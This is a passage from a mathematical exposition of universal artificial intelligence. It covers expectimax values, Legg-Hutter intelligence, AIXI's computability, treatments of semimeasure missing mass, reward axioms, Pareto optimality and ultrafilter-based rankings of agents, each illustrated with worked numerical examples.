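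$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:m}} \mu^\pi(h_{1:m})\, r_m .$$

A discounted score multiplies each $r_m$ by its weight $\gamma_m/\Gamma_1$.

### One cycle at a time

A recursive form breaks this sum into single cycles. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})$ be the expected total reward from cycle $k$ on, given the history so far. That total consists of $r_k$ and everything after it. Once the percept of cycle $k$ has arrived, the expected value of everything after it is $V^\pi_\mu(h_{1:k})$, by the same definition. Averaging over the possible actions and percepts of cycle $k$ gives

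$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k}) = \sum_{a_k} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}) \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k) \left[\, r_k + V^\pi_\mu(h_{1:k}) \right].$$

With discounting, the bracket becomes $\left[\gamma_k r_k + \Gamma_{k+1} V^\pi_\mu(h_{1:k})\right]/\Gamma_k$.

An agent that knows $\mu$ can choose the best action in each cycle, but it still has to average over the percepts, which it does not control. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the optimal value:

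$$V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k) \left[\, r_k + V^*_\mu(h_{1:k}) \right].$$

When written out over several cycles, the formula alternates between maximizing and averaging and is known as expectimax. It resembles a chess program's search through moves and replies, except that chance, not an opponent, determines the replies.

Suppose the house uses two-headed coins for one toss after three correct guesses in a row, the player has just guessed correctly twice, and two cycles remain. We work backward from the last cycle. If the next guess is correct, the coins after it have two heads, so a final guess of 2 is certain to win. If it is wrong, the best final guess is 1, which wins half the time. Guessing 1 now gives an expected reward of $\frac12(1+1) + \frac12(0+\frac12) = 1.25$, while guessing 0 or 2 gives $\frac14(1+1) + \frac34(0+\frac12) = 0.875$, so the optimal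 value is 1.25. An agent that always guesses 1 has an expected reward of $\frac12(1+0) + \frac12(0+\frac12) = 0.75$, because it loses the toss with the two-headed coins.

Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that some policy attains the optimal value after every history when rewards are bounded, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount weights have a finite sum. With unweighted totals, there may be no such policy, for example when waiting one more cycle always earns a little more. In that case $V^*_\mu$ is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds.

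### The slide and the alternation game

Legg and Hutter use two tiny environments to separate agents of different ability. In the first, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$, and climbing earns nothing. In the cycle after a climb, the agent slides down whatever it does, earning $2^{-k}$ if that is cycle $k$. An agent that always rests collects $1/32 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/16$. If the agent always chooses to climb, it slides down in cycles 2, 4, 6 and so on, and collects $1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/3$.

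The recursion confirms that no policy does better. Let $B_k$ be the optimal value for an agent at the bottom before cycle $k$. Then

$$B_k = \max\left\{\, 2^{-k-4} + B_{k+1},\;\; 2^{-(k+1)} + B_{k+2} \right\},$$

where the first option is resting and the second is climbing. All rewards halve with each cycle of delay, so $B_k = c\,2^{-k}$ for some constant $c$, and the equation reduces to $c = \max\{1/16 + c/2,\; 1/2 + c/4\}$. The solution is $c = 2/3$, for which climbing gives 2/3 and resting about 0.40, and so $B_1 = 1/3$.

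An agent that looks only at the next reward always prefers to rest. One that looks two cycles ahead prefers to climb, because climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. Random actions also help a little. The simplest learners that Legg and Hutter describe choose at random 10% of the time. If such an agent otherwise rests, it climbs with probability 0.05 whenever it is at the bottom, and the recursion gives it a value of about 0.082, compared with 0.0625 for never climbing.

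In the alternation game, the agent moves up or down and earns $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that always makes the same move earns nothing. An alternating agent earns a reward in every cycle from the second on, for a total of 1/2. A random agent changes its move half the time, so its expected total is 1/4.

In these totals, the agent acts before it receives the reward of the same cycle. Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, so every reward comes one cycle later and is half as large.

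| Game | Policy | Value if the agent moves first | Value if the environment moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | always rest | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Slide | random | 9/40 | 9/80 |
| Slide | always climb | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Alternation | fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Alternation | random | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Alternation | alternating | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Agents rank in the same order within each game under both conventions. But a random agent under one convention scores exactly as much as an alternating agent under the other, so anyone comparing published totals has to check the indexing.

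### What happens on average and what happens in a run

The random agent's value of 1/4 in the alternation game is an average over runs with very different totals. From the second cycle on, each reward depends on a separate 50% chance, and a run's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The variation comes mainly from early luck, because early rewards are large. Whether luck cancels out in a long run with equal rewards depends on the environment.

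Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin before the first cycle, then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the coin landed heads and 0 in every cycle if it landed tails. The expected reward frequency is 1/2 for every length of run, but each run has a frequency of either 1 or 0, with equal probability. If the environment instead tosses a new coin in every cycle, the expectation is still 1/2, but by the law of large numbers the frequency of a run approaches 1/2 with probability one.

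Suppose a second agent takes a safe option that gives a reward of 0.45 in every cycle. It ranks below an agent that takes the single toss, because 0.45 is less than the toss's expected reward of 0.5, even though it receives more reward in half of all runs, however long the runs last. Confirming this ranking by experiment requires many fresh runs. The average of $n$ runs with the single toss has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference of 0.05 reaches two standard errors after about 400 runs.

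Some theorems about learning agents concern expectations, such as the theorem that expectimax gives the best attainable value. The reward averaging times that Dong and colleagues use also concern expectations. Other theorems concern individual runs and hold with probability one, including the law of large numbers and the convergence of Solomonoff's predictions to the true probabilities when a computable measure generates the data. Hutter's theorem on the shared limit of average and discounted value does not involve probabilities, so we can apply it either to the expected rewards of the single-toss environment, where both limits are 1/2, or to a single run, where both are 1 or both are 0.

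For rewards between 0 and 1, convergence with probability one implies convergence in expectation, but the converse is false. For example, an agent could earn 1 in cycle $k$ with probability $1 - 1/k$ and 0 otherwise, independently of all other cycles. Its expected reward in cycle $k$ is $1 - 1/k$, which approaches the maximum. But because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, with probability one the agent earns 0 in infinitely many cycles, and its actual rewards do not converge to the maximum.

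### Which goals expected reward can represent

Preferring a certain 0.45 to an even chance of 0 or 1 is not a mistake, so ranking agents by expected reward needs a justification. The usual one comes from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who considered preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are histories. The theory has four axioms:

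- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third lottery C does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function $u$ on histories ranks every pair of lotteries by expected utility. This $u$ need not equal total reward. For example, someone who takes the certain 0.45 might have a utility equal to the square root of the reward frequency, which gives an expected utility of about 0.67 for the safe option and 0.5 for the toss.

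Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what else it takes for utility to be a sum of rewards. They first note an easy construction. If $u$ exists, let the reward of each cycle be the amount by which that cycle raises $u$. The rewards then add up to $u$, but each may depend on the entire history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest action and observation, they add a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same cycle $t$ in front of two lotteries A and B shrinks the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on $t$. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if

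$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

for some reward function $r$ and discount function $\gamma$ with values between 0 and 1, where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it.

The fifth axiom matters less than the first four for comparing agents in Hutter's framework, because an environment there may compute its rewards from everything that has happened. The preferences are then those of the environment's designer. Bowling and colleagues also cover this case, and let the designer send rewards that already include the discount, much as Legg and Hutter's environments with a limited total reward do.

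Several reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a taxi operator wants as much reward as possible while keeping average energy use within 1 unit. Plan A earns a reward of 1 and uses 1 unit, plan B earns 3 but uses 2, and plan C earns and uses nothing. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with A earns 0.5 on average, while the mixture with B earns 1.5 and uses exactly 1 unit, so B's mixture is better. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. An absolute priority, such as avoiding accidents first and saving time second, violates continuity, because no slow but safe trip is exactly as good as a fast one with some risk of an accident. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such ordered goals.

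Penalizing risk also causes problems. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 yields a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always yields 1. If the goal is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, the second policy is better whenever $\lambda > 2$. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom, because the right choice depends on the earlier reward, and suggest including that reward in the state. That fixes this example, but the penalty as a general rule also violates independence. With $\lambda = 3$, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each is mixed half and half with a certain total of 2, the scores become 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses the preference.

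For infinite runs, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected score is at least as high at every run length beyond some point. This rule ranks the agent that explores for 80 cycles above the one that always earns 0.9, but it leaves the learners with doubling runs and alternating rewards unranked. So even with complete preferences over lotteries, two policies may be incomparable.

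### Rewards without an upper limit

Expected reward must also be finite. If an environment gives a reward of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, each possible reward adds 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. An agent that always receives twice as much reward has the same infinite expectation.

Giving such environments very low probabilities does not always keep expected utility finite. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that this fails for an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, no smaller than a lower limit that a program can compute from the environment's description. If utility depends on percepts and is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility is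 always undefined.

This is because short programs can describe enormous numbers. A 200-bit program can easily describe $10^{100}$. If the environment that gives this much reward has probability $2^{-200}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, it still contributes around $6 \times 10^{39}$ to the expectation. A slightly longer program can describe $10^{10^{100}}$, and the environment that gives that reward contributes far more.

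The proof uses the function $B(n)$, the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before stopping. No computable function stays above $B$ for all large $n$. For each program, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces all percepts so far and then delivers percepts worth at least the number that program prints. The construction is mechanical, so some computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these environments shrink. The utilities outgrow that function infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the sum. Experience doesn't help, because these environments agree with the history so far and observing it can only make them more probable.

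de Blanc lists several ways out. Utility could depend on something other than percepts, the agent could consider fewer environments, or the utility function could be incomputable. For example, if the utility of a percept sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the expectation is finite even though the utility is unbounded. He considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves that for computable utility functions it is also the only one, since their expected utilities converge if and only if they are bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, discounting or a limit on the total is enough to bound utility.

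### When the probabilities add up to less than one

The calculations so far assume that every action leads to some percept. But a program that generates an environment may run forever without printing the next one, and no algorithm can identify all programs that do this. A theory that covers every program must therefore admit semimeasures, for which

$$\sum_{e_k} \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k) \leq 1.$$

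If the sum is 0.9, then 0.1 of the probability is not assigned to any percept. The value of a policy depends on how we interpret this missing probability.

When the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. A policy needs the latest percept to choose an action, so an agent that receives none can never act again. The paper proves that every policy has the same value in this environment as in one where the probabilities sum to 1 and death leads to a permanent state with reward 0. The recursive formula for value therefore implicitly assigns death a reward of 0.

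*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. With weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 has value $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 1$. An agent that always chooses action 2 survives to receive the reward of cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is $2\,(1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = 2/3$.

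Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but not if some are negative. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative. In the perilous environment, subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the value of the safe policy to $-2$ and that of the risky one to $-1/3$, which reverses their ranking. If the probabilities added up to 1, the subtraction would lower both values by 3 and leave the ranking unchanged. Under the death interpretation, choosing a range from 0 to 1 is therefore a substantive assumption about how bad it is for a run to end.

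Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing mass usually reflects a chance of death. They propose reading it as ignorance. A program that stops producing predictions leaves open what happens next, and any continuation is possible. Instead of one probability distribution over endless histories, a semimeasure then stands for a whole set of them, each of which distributes the missing mass in its own way. To obtain a single number, they use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility $u$ is

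$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\, db.$$

The missing mass counts toward each threshold $b$ only if every possible continuation would reach $b$. The result equals the lowest expected utility over all distributions in the set.

If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. The perilous environment has no reward below 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. This raises the risky policy's value by 2/3 to 4/3, and that policy now ranks above the safe one. The table also includes Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, which counts rewards only in histories that never end, and Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the percept probabilities to sum to 1.

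| Treatment of the missing mass | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only endless histories | 1 | 0 |
| Death with reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale to 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the Choquet integral, subtracting a constant from all rewards no longer affects the ranking, because every distribution in the set has total probability 1. But the value can depend on rewards that the environment never gives. If we added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of the risky policy would fall from 4/3 to 2/3, even though the environment would behave the same. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

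Counting rewards only from histories that never end is harder to defend. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other earns a tiny $\varepsilon$ and the interaction continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's original definition assigns the first action a value of 0, so an agent using that definition chooses $\varepsilon$ over 1, a problem the recursive form avoids.

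### How hard it is to find an optimal policy

Expectimax defines the optimal value, but that definition may not provide an algorithm for computing it. Leike and Hutter determine how far the optimal policies are from being computable. Their scale starts with computable policies, for which a program prints the right action and stops. Next are limit-computable policies, for which a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but no one can tell when it has done so.

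The Two Coins Game shows how the second level arises. Suppose a program gives the coins' probability of heads to any requested accuracy. Guessing 2 beats guessing 1 when this probability is above 2/3, and at exactly 2/3 both guesses win 4/9 of the time. Another program can start with the answer 1 and change it to 2 if the digits ever show a probability above 2/3. It changes its answer at most once and ends up with an optimal guess. But if the probability is exactly 2/3, it checks digits forever, because no finite number of digits can rule out a probability slightly above 2/3.

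Near-optimal policies, however, are computable in a known environment whose probabilities add up to 1, provided the discount is computable. If a loss of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable, an agent can ignore cycles so distant that they have very little weight, estimate the value of each action closely enough, and take the action with the highest estimate.

AIXI maximizes expected reward under a mixture of all environments on the list. This mixture is only a semimeasure, and the levels for AIXI are higher. They involve a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program stops.

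| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows an environment whose probabilities add up to 1 | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with the recursive value | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI counting only endless histories | limit computable with an oracle for machines that have a halting oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

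(The entries are for discounted rewards and give a level that suffices. For some reference machines, near-optimal policies in the last row are provably not limit computable.)

Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of reference machine. If it were, a computable environment could run AIXI's program and give reward 0 as long as the agent takes the actions the program outputs, and reward 1 forever once it takes any other action. The value AIXI assigns to following its own policy would eventually be close to 0. But this environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture and fits everything observed so far, so deviating would have a value of at least that weight. Deviating would eventually have the higher value, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal.

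A computable value can still be impractical to compute. When $\gamma = 0.95$, the first 90 cycles account for 99% of the weight, and a full expectimax search of the Two Coins Game over just those cycles covers $9^{90}$ histories, or about $10^{86}$.

The positive result for known environments requires the discount. For example, an environment can run more and more programs for more and more steps and pay $2^{-i}$ when program $i$ stops, whatever the agent does. This environment is computable and its total reward never exceeds 1, but the binary digits of that total encode which programs stop, so no algorithm can compute the value of any policy in it. Running the environment for longer gives better lower bounds on the total, but we can never tell how much reward is still to come.

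Comparing two given agents does not require an optimal policy. If both agents, the environment and the discount are computable and the probabilities add up to 1, a program can calculate both agents' values to any accuracy. If the values differ, the program will eventually determine which is higher. If they are equal, it can only put smaller and smaller bounds on the difference.

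## Combining many environments into one ranking of learners

One agent may do better than another in some environments and worse in others, so their values in each separate environment are not enough to rank them overall. In the Two Coins Game, an agent that always guesses 1 does better than one that always guesses 2 if the coins are fair, but worse if each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Ranking them across both versions of the game seems to require deciding how much each version counts.

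### Dominance without weights

Comparing policies by dominance avoids that decision. A policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every environment of the class and higher in at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In a small class, dominance can be enough to rank two policies. For example, if the coins' probability of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3, always guessing 1 dominates always guessing 2, because it does better for every such coin except the one at exactly 2/3, where they tie.

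However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so dominance never ranks one policy below another. Suppose that some policy $\sigma$ dominated $\pi$. Since $\sigma$ does better in some environment, the two policies must act differently after some history. Take a shortest such history, lasting $k-1$ cycles, and let $a$ be the action that $\pi$ takes next. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of this history whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes action $a$ in cycle $k$ and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies earn the same reward in the first $k-1$ cycles, but from cycle $k$ on, $\pi$ receives 1 in every cycle while $\sigma$ receives 0. The discounted value of $\pi$ is therefore higher by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, which contradicts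 the assumption that $\sigma$ dominates $\pi$.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of $\pi$. It is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain a finite list of percepts and one action. (The proof concerns deterministic policies. For policies that use chance, the environment can reward an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than $\sigma$ does.) An agent that always guesses 0 in the Two Coins Game is Pareto optimal, since some environment gives reward forever after a first guess of 0. Using a somewhat smaller class of environments does not avoid this result, because buddy environments need only finitely many hidden states. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

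Some buddy environments are much more contrived than others. If two agents first act differently after 1,000 typical tosses of the two fair coins, the environment's program has to contain those outcomes, which takes about 1,500 bits. Under dominance, even an environment this contrived can prevent one agent from ranking above another, whereas a weighted sum can give it almost no influence.

### Weighting environments by their complexity

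Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent, which later authors call Legg-Hutter intelligence, as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu .$$

The class $E$ contains the computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. It represents the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence. The value $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and it measures the agent's success there. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights the environment.

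Equal weights are impossible in an infinite class. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the probability that fair coin tosses, fed to the reference machine as a program, produce the shortest program for $\mu$. No valid program is the beginning of another, so at most one can come up, and the weights therefore sum to at most 1. Since no value exceeds 1, $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1.

Many other weights would also have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter choose these so that agents score higher for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to 4, and then 58. An agent that predicts 10 succeeds in the environment with the simple rule and fails in the one with the polynomial, but it gains overall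 because the simpler environment has the greater weight.

Good reasoning can still fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, except in round 13, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive by luck. But the program for this environment must specify which round is deadly. If that takes five extra bits, the environment has 1/32 of the weight of the version without a trap, so the lucky player gets little credit for surviving.

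Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. Their reason is that Occam's razor concerns hypotheses about the whole environment, including parts that do not affect reward, rather than the complexity of good policies. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By that standard, their intricate environment that always gives full reward is easy, since doing nothing is an optimal policy. A simple environment can also be difficult. For example, a short program can set the task of finding the prime factors of huge numbers and check the answers by multiplication, but no simple and fast method of finding the factors is known. Positive weights that depended only on difficulty would also have an infinite sum, because infinitely many environments have "do nothing" as an optimal policy and all of them would get the same weight.

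The formula gives low scores to specialists. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. A simple learner that records which actions were followed by reward should score higher. They also argue that a learner that keeps statistics on the last two cycles scores higher than one that keeps them on only the last, since it can exploit every regularity that the other can. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because the two-cycle learner has a larger table to fill and may pick up the simplest regularities later, when less reward remains. For more complex agents, Legg and Hutter say the order is usually hard to establish theoretically.

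### Three environments and their reward scales

Suppose that agents A and B differ only in three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Weighted value of A | Weighted value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2250 | 0.1250 |
| Second, 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0250 | 0.1125 |
| Third, 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0031 | 0.0281 |
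| Sum | | | | 0.253 | 0.266 |

B wins by only 0.0125. A's lead of 0.4 in the simplest environment contributes 0.1 after weighting, while B's leads of 0.7 and 0.8 in the other two contribute 0.1125 together. This result depends on the supposition that the agents tie in all other environments. Those environments can have a combined weight of up to 19/32, so modest differences there would easily outweigh B's margin.

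The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards in the second environment are multiplied by 0.8, the values there fall to 0.16 for A and 0.72 for B. The sums become 0.248 and 0.243, so A now ranks first, although both agents behave as before and the same policies are best in that environment. The order flips once the scale factor drops below 6/7. Halving the rewards in the third environment would produce an exact tie. Adding a constant to both agents' values in one environment raises both sums equally, so it doesn't change the order. Ranking by a weighted sum therefore treats a difference of 0.1 as the same amount of success in every environment, but it doesn't require equal values to mean equal success.

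The full sum includes versions of the same environment with rewards at 80%, 50% and 10% of the original. Each version has its own program, perhaps a few bits longer than the original's. The program's length on the reference machine determines how much that version counts. Someone who tests two agents on only a dozen programs must choose a scale by hand. A common remedy is to rescale each environment so that the worst possible policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the slide game, where the agent moves first, this would stretch the range from 1/16 to 1/3 to fill the interval from 0 to 1. But rescaling requires knowing the best and worst attainable values, which no general algorithm can calculate for Legg and Hutter's environments.

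### The policy with the highest score

Finding the policy that maximizes $\Upsilon$ looks like a problem about infinitely many environments, but it reduces to a problem about one. In the probability of a history, only the factor for the percepts differs between environments, so the weighted sum can move inside the expectation. With $w_\mu$ for the weight of $\mu$,

$$\sum_\mu w_\mu V^\pi_\mu = V^\pi_\xi, \qquad \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_\mu w_\mu\, \mu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}),$$

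where $\mu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ is the probability that $\mu$ produces the percepts $e_1, \dots, e_m$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$. An agent's intelligence is thus its value in the mixture $\xi$. AIXI is by definition an optimal policy for this mixture, and so it has the highest score.

For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI's choice in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[\, r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

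The last sum covers every program $p$ that makes the reference machine $U$ output percepts beginning $e_1, \dots, e_m$ when given the actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$. A program of $\ell(p)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The percepts include those the agent has already received, so the sum excludes programs that contradict its experience, and this is how AIXI learns. The formula also covers environments with chance, because programs can use some of their own bits as coin tosses. The bracket is the total reward over the remaining cycles, with each $r_i$ multiplied by $\gamma_i$ if rewards are discounted. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax search over future actions and percepts, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest value.

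A mixture of two environments illustrates the learning. If the Two Coins Game with fair coins has complexity 2 and the version with heads probability 0.8 has complexity 5, the initial odds are 8 to 1 in favor of fair coins. Two heads are $0.64/0.25 = 2.56$ times as likely with the biased coins. After one toss with two heads, the mixture gives probability 0.34 to two heads and 0.46 to one head, so the best guess is still one head. After two such tosses in a row, the probabilities are 0.426 and 0.419, and the best guess becomes two heads. If the biased version had complexity 8, the best guess would change only after five such tosses.

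The claim that AIXI maximizes $\Upsilon$ is exactly true only if AIXI and $\Upsilon$ use the same class of environments, weights and scoring. The one-line formula for AIXI weights each environment using all the programs that compute it, not just the shortest. Leike and Hutter note that the resulting mixture is equivalent to the one based on shortest programs, but not necessarily equal to it. The formula also leaves out the reward from any run that ends before cycle $m$, which the recursive value would include. A maximum is certain to exist only if rewards are discounted, as they are in Leike and Hutter's version of the score.

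No policy scores 0 or 1, because one computable environment gives reward 1 forever and another gives 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as desired by storing AIXI's first actions in an astronomically large table, so a very high score does not prove that an agent learns anything. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes this kind of universal agent as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

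### Scores below zero

With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent that acts at random gets a positive score, and it isn't obvious how much of another agent's score reflects ability. Allowing negative rewards provides a natural zero. Alexander and Hutter proved a symmetry result for this case, which Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, summarize. For any agent $\pi$, let the dual agent $\bar\pi$ do what $\pi$ would do if every reward in the history had the opposite sign. It pursues punishment as skilfully as $\pi$ pursues reward. If the reference machine is sufficiently unbiased, then

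$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

To see why, give each environment $\mu$ a mirror image $\bar\mu$ that is identical except that the sign of every reward is flipped. When $\bar\pi$ acts in $\bar\mu$, it takes the same actions as $\pi$ in $\mu$ and receives the opposite rewards, so $V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu} = -V^\pi_\mu$. If every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, summing over all environments gives the result. The total rewards must also converge, and an upper limit alone no longer guarantees this.

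An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its negative and must be 0. This is true of an agent that acts at random and of one that always guesses 1. It is even true of the learner that counts heads in the Two Coins Game and guesses the most likely number, because it uses only the observations. This learner does well in the ordinary game but loses just as much in the mirror image, where correct guesses are punished. On a scale from 0 to 1, these agents would score 1/2. A machine that needs extra bits to describe punishments would break the symmetry and move their scores away from the midpoint.

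### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, avoids both weights and reward scales by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the lead does not matter, so multiplying an environment's rewards by 10,000 leaves its vote unchanged. In the three-environment example, B wins by two votes to one at any scale. Alexander restricts the method to deterministic agents and environments with convergent total rewards, some of which may be negative.

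He objects that $\Upsilon$ depends on the reference machine, and that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. The second objection is overstated because, although each complex environment has a tiny weight, there are a great many of them. Most of the $2^{100}$ indices of 100 bits have a complexity of about $100 + K(100)$, so their combined weight is roughly $2^{100} \times 2^{-100-K(100)} = 2^{-K(100)}$. This is small, but much larger than $2^{-100}$ because the number 100 has a short program, and indices of every other length also add weight.

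Voting by simple majority has a defect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose that three agents always go left, straight on or right, and have these values:

| Environment | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

"Left" beats "straight on" in the first and third environments, "straight on" beats "right" in the first and second, and "right" beats "left" in the second and third. Each agent loses to another in two of the three environments, so there is no best agent by majority. A weighted sum cannot produce such a cycle because it gives every agent a single number. With infinitely many environments, "most environments" also has no clear meaning.

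An ultrafilter replaces the majority rule. It is a collection of sets of environments, which we can think of as the winning blocs, with four properties:

- The empty set does not win.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc yields another winning bloc.
- For every set of environments, either that set or its complement wins.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

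The fourth property rules out cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the two blocs overlap. The overlap is a winning bloc, so A ranks above C.

With finitely many voters, this property makes one voter a dictator. In the example, "left" beats "straight on" thanks to the first and third environments, and "straight on" beats "right" thanks to the first and second. If both pairs are winning blocs, the first environment alone must be one too, and it then decides every comparison. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is a similar result about elections. For finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship can respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates by the voters' preferences between those two alone. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that infinitely many voters allow other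 solutions, which correspond to ultrafilters in which no single voter is a winning bloc. Alexander concedes that environments cannot vote in every possible pattern, so his problem might have solutions outside their theorem, but he expects them to be hard to find.

Letting a single environment dictate the ranking is a poor way to compare agents. For any agent and any deterministic environment, Alexander constructs a second agent that ignores all percepts and replays the actions the first agent takes in that environment. Both earn the same reward there, so an agent that cannot respond to anything ties with one that can.

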